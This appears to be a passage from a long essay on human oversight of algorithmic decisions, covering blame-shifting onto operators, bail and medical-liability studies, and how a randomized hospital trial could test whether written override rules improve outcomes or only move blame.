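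Appeals also collect similar mistakes in one place. A moderator who sees one hateful comment in Slovak can't tell that the filters miss many others. The Slovak group digiQ submitted a series of such posts, and Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platforms in 84% of those it could review. Because digiQ chose which posts to submit, 84% is not the platforms' error rate for Slovak, but it is a good reason to test their filters in that language.

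Appeals are slow. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, and the Oversight Board published its decision on the Indian video about eight months after Meta removed it, though Meta had already restored the post by then. A two-month delay in restoring a family photograph does little harm, but a warning about tomorrow's election would be restored too late to be useful. Wrongly leaving a post up can be even harder to undo, because people may already have seen a threat by the time a reviewer removes it.

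Many people never appeal. Platforms must tell users about the outside bodies, but Appeals Centre Europe says they do it badly, and it received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about seven months. The Centre's forms come in seven languages, so a Slovak speaker can contest a post in Slovak but has to explain the complaint in another language. The Centre does not take cases about hacked accounts or impersonation. People with suspended accounts can apply, but they seldom get a decision on the merits.

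Organised groups, by contrast, can submit disputes in bulk. The three civil society groups brought nearly half of the disputes over posts left up that the Centre decided on the merits, and it found for them 68% of the time. The published totals imply a rate of roughly 58% for everyone else. After one Champions League match, another organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, and the Centre reversed Meta's decision in all 20 it had reviewed by the time of its report. These groups may well be right about the posts they report, but their choice of posts helps determine the reversal rate and which faults come to light.

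In the example of one million removals, 12,000 people have a post wrongly removed and never appeal. Some may not know that they can, and others may not think it worth the trouble. Even a perfect appeals process would not correct these mistakes, and the platform can find them only by sampling decisions that nobody contested.

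## Who is blamed when an override rule exists

If a hospital wrongly sends a patient home on an AI tool's recommendation and the patient dies, people will ask whether the fault lies with the doctor who accepted the recommendation, the managers who bought the tool, the company that built it, or the committee that wrote the override rule. A written criterion may change whom people hold responsible without making such deaths any rarer, which would be blame shifting.

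### Operators who take the blame for a system

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators did make matters worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But a relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

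Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. One of the pilots responded to a stall warning by raising the nose when he should have lowered it. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing the stall. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, as if lowering the nose were the mistake. Airbus knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

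Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the autopilot does this and the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Days after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later found that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's factory-fitted safety features were off while the software was driving. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

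Operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault. Nearly two years passed before the accidents became public, and by then investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects unfair blame to be most likely right after a highly publicised accident.

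Her cases are famous accidents, so they show how unfair blame can arise but not how often it does. She studied American news coverage and public opinion rather than legal liability. The operators did make mistakes, so a fair account would have held them partly responsible while also blaming others.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore let agencies adopt poor algorithms with a clear conscience, while front-line staff are held responsible for the results.

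Agencies and vendors can also promote an algorithm for its accuracy, then point to human oversight when people criticize it. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about support for job seekers. When the public objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed the investigation rather than the technology, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Officers would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches, which is closer to identifying suspects themselves than to checking the system's work.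 Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers because they chose to use the system.

He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides, agencies should improve it or stop using it.

The Austrian and Detroit cases don't prove that oversight policies cause blame shifting, since officials could blame their staff without one. Green's criticism is strongest where a policy is vague. Many of the documents call for "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines it. A criterion that specifies what staff should look for and do is less open to that criticism.

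### How a rule can protect the person who follows it

A vague instruction lets managers decide after an accident what the operator should have done. A clear criterion settles this beforehand, so an operator who followed it has a defence. If following it caused the harm, people can ask who wrote it. In the Brazilian bus case, the Oversight Board similarly traced the wrongful removal to Meta's internal guidance.

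If this protection matters to people, they should decide differently once they have a rule to point to. Albright (2025) tested this with bail decisions in Kentucky in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case, sometimes including the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high, based on a score from 0 to 24). The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to be released.

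In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail ("lenient bail") for everyone at low or moderate risk (a score below 14). It made no recommendation for people at high risk and did not change how risk was calculated. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright compares two theories. If a recommendation affects judges only by conveying a prediction, the law should have had no effect, because judges already had access to the risk levels. The second theory is that the recommendation lets judges share the criticism with the legislature if someone they release without money bail commits a crime or misses court. In that case, lenient decisions should become more common, but only for the people the recommendation covers.

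The second theory fits the data better. In about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, for people at low or moderate risk relative to people at high risk. Judges still overrode about half of the recommendations.

Part of the rise may have had another cause. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright separates the two effects by comparing people just either side of a cutoff:

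| Gap in lenient bail at the cutoff | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high risk (label and, after the law, recommendation differ) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low or moderate risk (only the label differs) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the upper cutoff, the gap grew by 6.2 points. At the lower cutoff, where the recommendation was the same on both sides, the gap before the law was about 80% of the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges already used the labels in about 80% of cases. The label alone could account for at most 8.1 points at the upper cutoff (6.5 divided by 0.8). Judges starting to use the labels in the other 20% of cases could therefore explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, leaving 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16% of people just above the cutoff received lenient bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions in these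 marginal cases by 30% to 40%.

Judges may also have learned something from the recommendation itself. A judge can learn from the label "moderate" only that the risk is higher than "low", but might infer from a recommendation to release that legislators found the risk acceptable. This can't easily explain why the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, for people arrested for misdemeanours with a score of zero. Judges must already have known that these people were low-risk.

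Other explanations are harder to rule out. Judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or some may have preferred not to give a reason. The law also made many other changes, although Albright excluded offences for which the law had police issue citations instead of making arrests.

Nobody measured whether judges received less criticism, so the evidence on that point is anecdotal. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. The Kentucky study also measures only judges' decisions, not the behavior of the additional people they released. Protection from blame could lead people to follow a bad recommendation as readily as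 a good one.

### Mock jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

A doctor who harms a patient may have to persuade a jury that the treatment was reasonable. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave potential jurors in the United States one of several versions of a scenario about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers recruited about 2,000 adults and analysed 1,356 answers, excluding the others mainly because participants failed comprehension checks.

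In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, where a higher rating means less blame.

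| Treatment the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 sample, participants rated the doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI supported the doctor's decision, whichever dose the patient received, and 0.68 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose. In the 2023 sample of American adults, these differences were smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the later study also worded its question differently and asked participants to imagine they were jurors.

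A doctor is therefore safest from blame accepting the AI's advice when it recommends the standard dose. If it recommends the high dose, rejecting the advice gives the doctor no clear protection, because giving standard care counts in their favour but disagreeing with the AI counts against them.

Every patient in these stories was harmed, because a malpractice case requires harm. Overrides that prevent harm rarely reach court, so doctors get no credit there for them. Suppose the doctor with the discharge tool counts the risk of a lawsuit as an extra loss of 4 if an override ends badly and an extra loss of 1 if following the tool ends badly. In the threshold formula, H rises from 2 to 6 and G from 10 to 11, so she overrides only when the chance of a tool error is above 35%, although the patient's interests justify an override above 17%.

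Radiologists face a similar problem when an AI finds something that they miss. Jurors can ask why the radiologist rejected the AI's finding, even though it is only a prediction. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which laypeople judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The next table shows how many sided with the patient, using figures from 2 Minute Medicine (2025).

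| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Using an AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist no statistically significant protection from blame compared with using no AI. The AI's matching mistake helped the radiologist more when participants learned how often its negative results were wrong, presumably because they could then see that such a finding is easy to miss. Hospitals should therefore record their systems' error rates, for the sake of staff as well as patients.

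The same group then tested whether the order of work affects blame, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a brain scan although the AI had correctly flagged it. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already on screen, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had first read it without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

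The radiologist's conclusion and the patient's injury were the same in both versions. The extra reading reduced blame by 22 percentage points but prevented no harm, so it only shifted blame. In a real hospital, reading twice might also catch more bleeds, or it might make radiologists cling to their first answer. According to Penn State, one of the researchers worries about biases that discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer, so a practice would have to weigh the time against the legal protection.

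Participants in all of these experiments read a short account and answered alone, whereas jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate together. Many claims also settle before trial. Both chemotherapy studies used the same story, and people may judge an emergency or a less familiar treatment differently. The results are better evidence of whether an AI's advice raises or lowers a doctor's blame than of how many doctors would lose in court.

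### What courts and regulators have decided

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court required each score to come with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

Green objects that this gives judges contradictory guidance. A score is useless if it may only confirm the sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. The ruling makes the judge responsible for the sentence, but a general warning about errors does not help the judge recognise a wrong score.

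Medicine has produced fewer precedents. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still not enough real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an opinion article that month reported that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had also received referrals about doctors misusing AI. These are only accusations, so they don't show how a court or regulator would treat a doctor who followed a written override rule.

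Doctors may be liable for the mistake if they follow wrong advice, and for ignoring available information if they reject correct advice. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for an error. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports the advice that doctors should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it. Most override policies ask for a reason only when staff reject the recommendation, so a doctor who followed bad advice has no record of their reasoning.

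### Two versions of one clause

An override rule can move blame onto the operator, move it onto whoever wrote the rule, or take it off the operator without giving it to anyone else. The outcome often depends on the rule's wording. Suppose the hospital with the discharge tool is choosing between two clauses, both invented for this example.

**Version 1:** "The doctor remains responsible for every discharge and must override the tool whenever its recommendation is clinically inappropriate."

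**Version 2:** "The doctor must keep in hospital any patient who has fainted in the past 24 hours. In other cases the doctor may follow the tool, or override it and record the reason. The medical director is accountable for harm to patients whose doctors followed this rule."

| What happened | Who answers under version 1 | Who answers under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor sent home a patient who had fainted that morning | The doctor | The doctor |
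| The doctor followed the tool, but the patient had a warning sign that the rule does not list | The doctor | The medical director |
| The doctor noted a reason and kept the patient in, and the patient caught an infection on the ward | Probably the doctor | The medical director |

Version 1 makes the doctor responsible for almost everything, because anyone can call a recommendation "clinically inappropriate" once it has gone wrong. Similarly, US aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Elish reports that courts have consistently held pilots liable on that basis, even as computers have taken over more of the flying. However, pilots have a much more precise rule for collision warnings.

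Without its last sentence, version 2 would take blame off the doctor without assigning it to anyone else. In the second case, the doctor could say she had followed the rule, the developer could say a doctor had made the decision, and the hospital would have named no one to answer for the missing warning sign. Nobody would have much reason to add the sign to the list, so the next patient with it might also go home.

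Naming the medical director helps only if the director can change the rule and switch off the tool. If the hospital names a safety officer who can do neither, it has only shifted the blame to another person without control. The clause can't bind a court, so a patient may still sue the doctor. But the hospital can decide whom it disciplines and promise to support staff who followed the rule.

Version 2 protects the doctor equally whether she follows the tool or overrides it for a recorded reason. If it protected only doctors who follow the tool, a doctor who knew that a patient had nobody at home would be safer keeping quiet. The mock jurors already tended to favour doctors who accepted the AI's advice, so a hospital has reason not to add to the pressure to accept it.

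### What an operator needs before blame is fair

Before blaming an operator for a wrong decision, an institution should check whether the operator could have made the right one. The examples are failures from other fields, and in each the operators lacked something they needed.

| What the operator needs | What to check | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Could the person examine the case and act before the deadline? | Robodebt staff, whose performance targets rewarded volume |
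| Information | Did the person have the facts that showed the recommendation was wrong? | Three Mile Island, where the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water |
| Authority | Could the person change the decision without someone else's permission? | England's 2020 exam grades, where the advisory group could not alter how the algorithm was applied |
| No penalty for a justified override | What happened to colleagues who overrode for good reasons? | Polish job offices, where some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides |

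Operators also need practice working without the automation. The two junior pilots on the Air France flight had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, and had to fly by hand in an emergency the automation could no longer handle. They had more than four minutes and full authority over the aircraft, but these were of little use without skill in flying by hand.

Even when an operator has all of this, the people who chose the system may share the blame. Green argues that oversight policies weaken the accountability of agency leaders and vendors even where the oversight works. A doctor who ignores a listed warning sign is at fault, but so is a hospital that knew its tool kept missing that sign and still used it.

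An institution can check whether an operator had the time, information and authority to override by looking at the system's logs, the screen the operator saw and the written policy. Penalties are harder to trace, because a manager can discourage overrides without writing anything down. The most useful cases to examine are overrides that were justified at the time but turned out badly. If the people who made them later received worse appraisals or lost shifts, their colleagues have probably noticed, even if the written policy rules out penalties.

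## Testing whether a rule improves outcomes or only moves blame

Suppose a group of hospitals adopts version 2 of the discharge clause, and a year later its incident reviewers blame doctors less often. The doctors may be making fewer mistakes, or making the same mistakes and citing the rule in their defense. Comparing the two years can't show which, because the patients, the staff and the tool will have changed too. A randomized trial could distinguish the two explanations if it varied the written criteria and the protection from blame separately.

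### A trial with four groups

The hospitals randomly assign doctors to four groups. Two groups get the written criteria, while the other two may override the tool whenever they think it is wrong. One group of each kind also gets a promise that the hospital will not discipline anyone who followed procedure. In every group, procedure means reading the patient's file and recording a reason for the decision, so doctors without criteria also have a procedure to follow. The trial does not test protection from lawsuits.

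A fifth group, in which the system acts alone, would show whether human involvement improves outcomes. No hospital should let an unproven tool discharge patients by itself. A job office could more safely let its algorithm assign some categories automatically, if job seekers can get a wrong category changed quickly.

The table gives three explanations of what the criteria and the promise do, with the results that each predicts.

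| Measure | The criteria improve decisions | The criteria only move blame | Fear of blame was the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in final decisions | Fewer in both groups with criteria | The same in all four groups | Fewer in both groups with protection |
| Override accuracy | Higher with criteria | The same with and without criteria | Could rise or fall, because doctors with protection override more |
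| Stated reasons | Facts that the file confirms and that go with real errors | The rule's own wording, whether or not the file supports it | More private information from doctors with protection |
| Fault for the same error | Similar with and without criteria | Moves between doctors and others when criteria exist | Moves away from doctors with protection, while errors also fall |

The explanations can be true at the same time. If errors decrease only in the group that has both the criteria and the promise, the criteria probably work but doctors are afraid to use them without the promise. Albright's study of Kentucky bail gives some reason to expect the promise alone to change decisions, though not necessarily for the better.

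### Choosing the measures

The hospitals have to define an error before the trial starts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe the "omitted payoff" problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts. A judge may choose a sentence partly as punishment, so researchers who count only reoffending can mistake a different aim for a bad prediction. Similarly, a doctor who keeps a patient in hospital because the patient has nobody at home would appear to have made an error if the trial counted only medical complications.

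Evaluators need to split the override rate by whether the recommendation was right. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so only about 32% of overrides rejected wrong advice. The AI was right in 75% of trials, while participants followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 64%, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

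Total accuracy can also hide a change in how readily people act. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that recommendations shifted people's thresholds for acting without improving their ability to tell the cases apart, and that experts' thresholds shifted as much as novices'. The thresholds also changed during the experiment, but only for people who saw recommendations. The hospitals should therefore report missed errors and needless overrides separately each month.

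For delay, the longest waits matter more than the average. Four late treatments were enough to end the Philadelphia hard-stop trial. The hospitals should also compare errors and delays between groups of patients, for example by sex, age and ethnicity.

Measuring blame takes two panels of reviewers. The first panel reads each case with every mention of the criteria and the promise removed, so its members don't know which group the doctor was in. They divide 100 points of fault among the doctor, the managers, the developer, whoever set the override policy, and the patient. The second panel does the same with the complete file. Suppose the panels agree about doctors who had no criteria, but the second panel assigns 20 fewer points to doctors who had them. The doctors' conduct can't explain that gap, because both panels judged the same cases, so the rule has moved blame. The first panel should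 also guess each doctor's group, to check whether the removal hid it.

The list of parties has to be complete. In a mock-juror experiment, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), many participants blamed an AI system, and when the researchers took the AI off the list, that blame often moved to its user or the victim. The details of a case also affect how people assign blame. Clinicians in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) divided liability for an AI's prescription among five parties. When the AI had not asked a clinician to review the prescription, they held its developer more responsible if the AI had been highly confident than if the AI had been unsure. The panels therefore need cases from each group that are as alike as possible.

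### Outcomes that nobody sees

Patients kept in hospital pose the same difficulty as detained defendants, because nobody learns how the patients would have fared at home. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also limits what staff learn from experience. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor learns how well a machine performed only after acting, for instance by taking a biopsy. A doctor who always accepted the advice not to take one would never discover if it was wrong.

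Random assignment avoids much of the problem, as a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it the first randomized field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only for even-numbered cases. The PSA is a set of risk scores with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature.

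The interim data cover 1,891 people. These are the results for new crimes:

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943) | Judge saw the PSA (948) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature release, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature release, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Cash bail was needless if the person would have committed no crime after a signature release, but nobody can count such people directly. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compare needless bail in cases with and without a PSA. PSAs were assigned to cases at random, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would have committed no crime if released on a signature. The share of cases in which the judge gave such a person a signature release was 0.7 percentage points higher with the PSA, so the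 share with needless bail must have been 0.7 points lower. The share of cases in which a release was followed by a new crime was also lower, by 1.1 points. Added before rounding, the two changes amount to 1.7 points fewer errors.

That difference could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error on these raw counts is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and also found no significant improvement. The method assumes that the PSA affected defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would be false if, for example, a judge told defendants their scores.

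The court calculated a PSA recommendation for every case, but the PSA never decided a case alone. The judge overrode 232 (24%) of the recommendations he or she saw. In 162 of these cases, the PSA recommended bail and the judge chose a signature release, so the outcome of release is known. In the other 70, the PSA recommended a signature release and the judge required bail. The judge could have been right in all 70 or in none, which could shift the comparison between judge and PSA by up to 7.4 points either way. Even with that uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have required needless bail more often than the judge did. Angelova and colleagues studied a different tool elsewhere and found the opposite ranking for most judges, so a hospital can't assume that either result applies to its own staff.

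*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports final results showing that the PSA changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature release when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Outcomes did not improve, with 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% of the others committing a new crime.

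One likely reason is that the scores predicted misconduct poorly. Another is that bail made little difference. The researchers estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5% of people. If the PSA changed the decision for 13% of a group and one in 20 of those people responded, the group's crime rate would change by less than one percentage point. An override rule also can't improve outcomes much if the decisions it changes have little effect, so the hospitals should test theirs on decisions that strongly affect patients.

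Random assignment measures average differences but doesn't identify which individual decisions were wrong. To find those, the hospitals can closely examine a random selection of cases, called an audit sample. Staff might phone the patients after 30 days, or two specialists might judge each file without seeing what the tool or the doctor chose. Where both options are acceptable, an institution can also choose between them at random. For example, the job office could give a random 5% of its low-support group the higher level of support to find out whether the extra support helps, which it can't learn from its old records.

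### Planted cases in intensive care

The testers know the right answer to a planted case in advance, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors this way in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a mock ward with a mannequin, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the doses that an AI system supposedly recommended. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six dangerously high or low. Doctors then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

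| | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 76 | 152 |
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor wanted a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |

The fair comparison is 83% for unsafe advice against 29% for safe advice. The article's abstract compares 92% with 29%, but the 92% includes doctors who only asked for another opinion, and the 29% does not.

These rates imply about 63 stops of unsafe advice and 44 of safe advice, so about 59% of stops caught unsafe advice. That share depends on how many unsafe recommendations the researchers planted. If only 5% of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones, and the share would fall to about 13%. The hospitals can use planted cases to compare how often each group catches errors, but not to estimate how accurate overrides are in daily work.

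The doctors probably caught more errors than they would on a real ward, because the unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the researchers had told them that the system lacked testing in live use. But stopping safe advice was not always a mistake, because experts disagree on the best doses for sepsis. A nurse also tried up to three times to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two doctors, both junior, gave up their objections.

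In the discharge trial, all four groups should get the same planted cases, and a safety reviewer must intercept each one before anyone acts on it. Some cases should meet a listed condition, such as a recent faint, and others should contain a danger that the rule does not mention. Doctors with criteria may catch more of the listed dangers but fewer of the unlisted ones if they stop looking after checking the list.

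The hospitals should also plant cases in which the rule gives the wrong answer. One could be a patient who fainted at the sight of a needle and is at greater risk from infection on the ward than at home. If doctors with the promise follow the rule in such cases more often than doctors without it, protection from blame is making their decisions worse.

### Assigning doctors rather than patients

The trial assigns doctors rather than patients to groups because a doctor can't forget the criteria between one patient and the next. People also change how they use a system as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They separate the immediate effect of first use from the habituation effect of repeated use.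 Suppose criteria reduce errors by three percentage points at first, but the reduction shrinks to one point within six months as doctors grow careless. A two-week trial would find a reduction of nearly three points, although the lasting reduction is one.

To measure the two effects separately, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the assistance throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at staggered dates. Results from those who stop show whether people judge better or worse on their own afterwards. This design leaves fewer people in the main comparison, between those who always have the assistance and those who never do, so a hospital with few doctors may prefer to use only those two groups.

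In the Wisconsin trial, the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA, so what the judge learned from seeing it in about half the cases could have influenced decisions in the rest. Imai and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it, but they acknowledge that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

Patients still have to be assigned to doctors by chance, for example through a rota, or one group of doctors might get sicker patients. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, similarly suggests assigning advisors to students at random to separate the effect of the advisors' discretion from that of the algorithm.

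### How many decisions the trial needs

Suppose doctors without criteria make the wrong final decision in 10% of cases, and the hospitals hope to reduce this to 8%. The usual formula for the number of decisions on each side of the comparison is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which is called its power. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 decisions.

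That figure treats every decision as independent, but some doctors tend to be consistently more accurate than others. If each doctor makes m decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions. With 50 decisions per doctor and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, so each side needs about 6,350 decisions from 127 doctors. Collecting 200 decisions from each doctor would only reduce the number of doctors to 80 on each side.

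Doctors with and without the promise both count towards the comparison of criteria with no criteria, so the four groups together need about 12,700 decisions from 254 doctors. To test whether the promise changes the effect of the criteria by two points, the trial would need four times as many decisions, or about 50,800.

Planted cases are more practical for that question. If doctors without criteria catch 60% of planted errors and doctors with criteria catch 80%, about 80 planted cases in each group are enough to detect the difference, before allowing for the correlation.

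Cases where doctors disagree with the tool provide most of the information about whether they improve on it. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so neither does better. Suppose doctors override 100 of 1,000 recommendations and are right in 60 of those cases, while the tool is right in 40. The doctors have made 20 more correct decisions than the tool would have, regardless of how many of the other 900 were correct. Detecting a 60–40 split with 80% power takes about 194 overrides, or about 1,940 decisions at this override rate.

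The hospitals should therefore review every override but only a random sample of the recommendations that doctors followed. They need the sample because the doctor and the tool may make the same mistake, and the criteria are meant to prompt overrides that doctors would otherwise miss. With 6,350 decisions and an override rate of 10%, checking every override and a tenth of the rest means reading about 1,200 files. The estimate of shared mistakes is less precise than it would be with a full review, because each error in the sample stands for ten.

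### What researchers have compared so far

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned staff to written override criteria or free discretion, let alone also varied their protection from blame, though a short search could have missed one in a specialist journal. The Wisconsin trial tested the PSA's recommendations but not a rule for overriding them, because judges could ignore the PSA for any reason.

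The onboarding experiments by Mozannar and colleagues come closest to testing whether a rule improves outcomes or only moves blame. They taught people written rules about when to ignore an AI. This helped on one task but not on another, and no participant risked blame.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of written guidance. Participants searched online to check long answers from GPT-4, an early OpenAI model. Half of them also received structured advice from the same model on how to research its claims. The advice gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is a reason not to let a system write the checklist for its own review. It is weaker evidence about override criteria, because the advice covered how to check an answer, not when to reject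 it.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes a retail field experiment in which Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants' changes to a planning system's advice lowered profit overall but raised it for growing products with little sales history. A retailer could turn this finding into a rule that merchants may override the system only for products with, say, less than a year of sales. It would then have to test the rule on new products.

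Evidence on decisions and evidence on blame come from separate studies. The probation records can be used to compare listed overrides with discretionary ones, but cases were not randomly assigned to the two types, and the records don't measure blame. The mock-juror experiments measured blame, but the injury was the same in every version, so they could not detect any improvement in care.

### Monitoring after adoption

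A rule that passes its trial may stop working later. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of sentencing by Stevenson and Doleac in which an algorithm's recommendations had less influence on judges as time passed. The hospitals should keep these records for every recommendation:

| What to log | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|
| Model version, recommendation and stated confidence | Whether an update changed the results |
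| The doctor's decision, the condition cited and the supporting facts | Which conditions pick out real errors |
| Time from recommendation to action | Delay |
| Free beds, shift and date | Whether workload, rather than judgment, changed the override rate |
| The patient's later outcome or an audit result | Errors |
| Complaints, discipline and appraisals that followed | Who took the blame |

Free beds belong on the list because capacity can affect overrides, as it appeared to in the homelessness services that Pokharel and colleagues studied.

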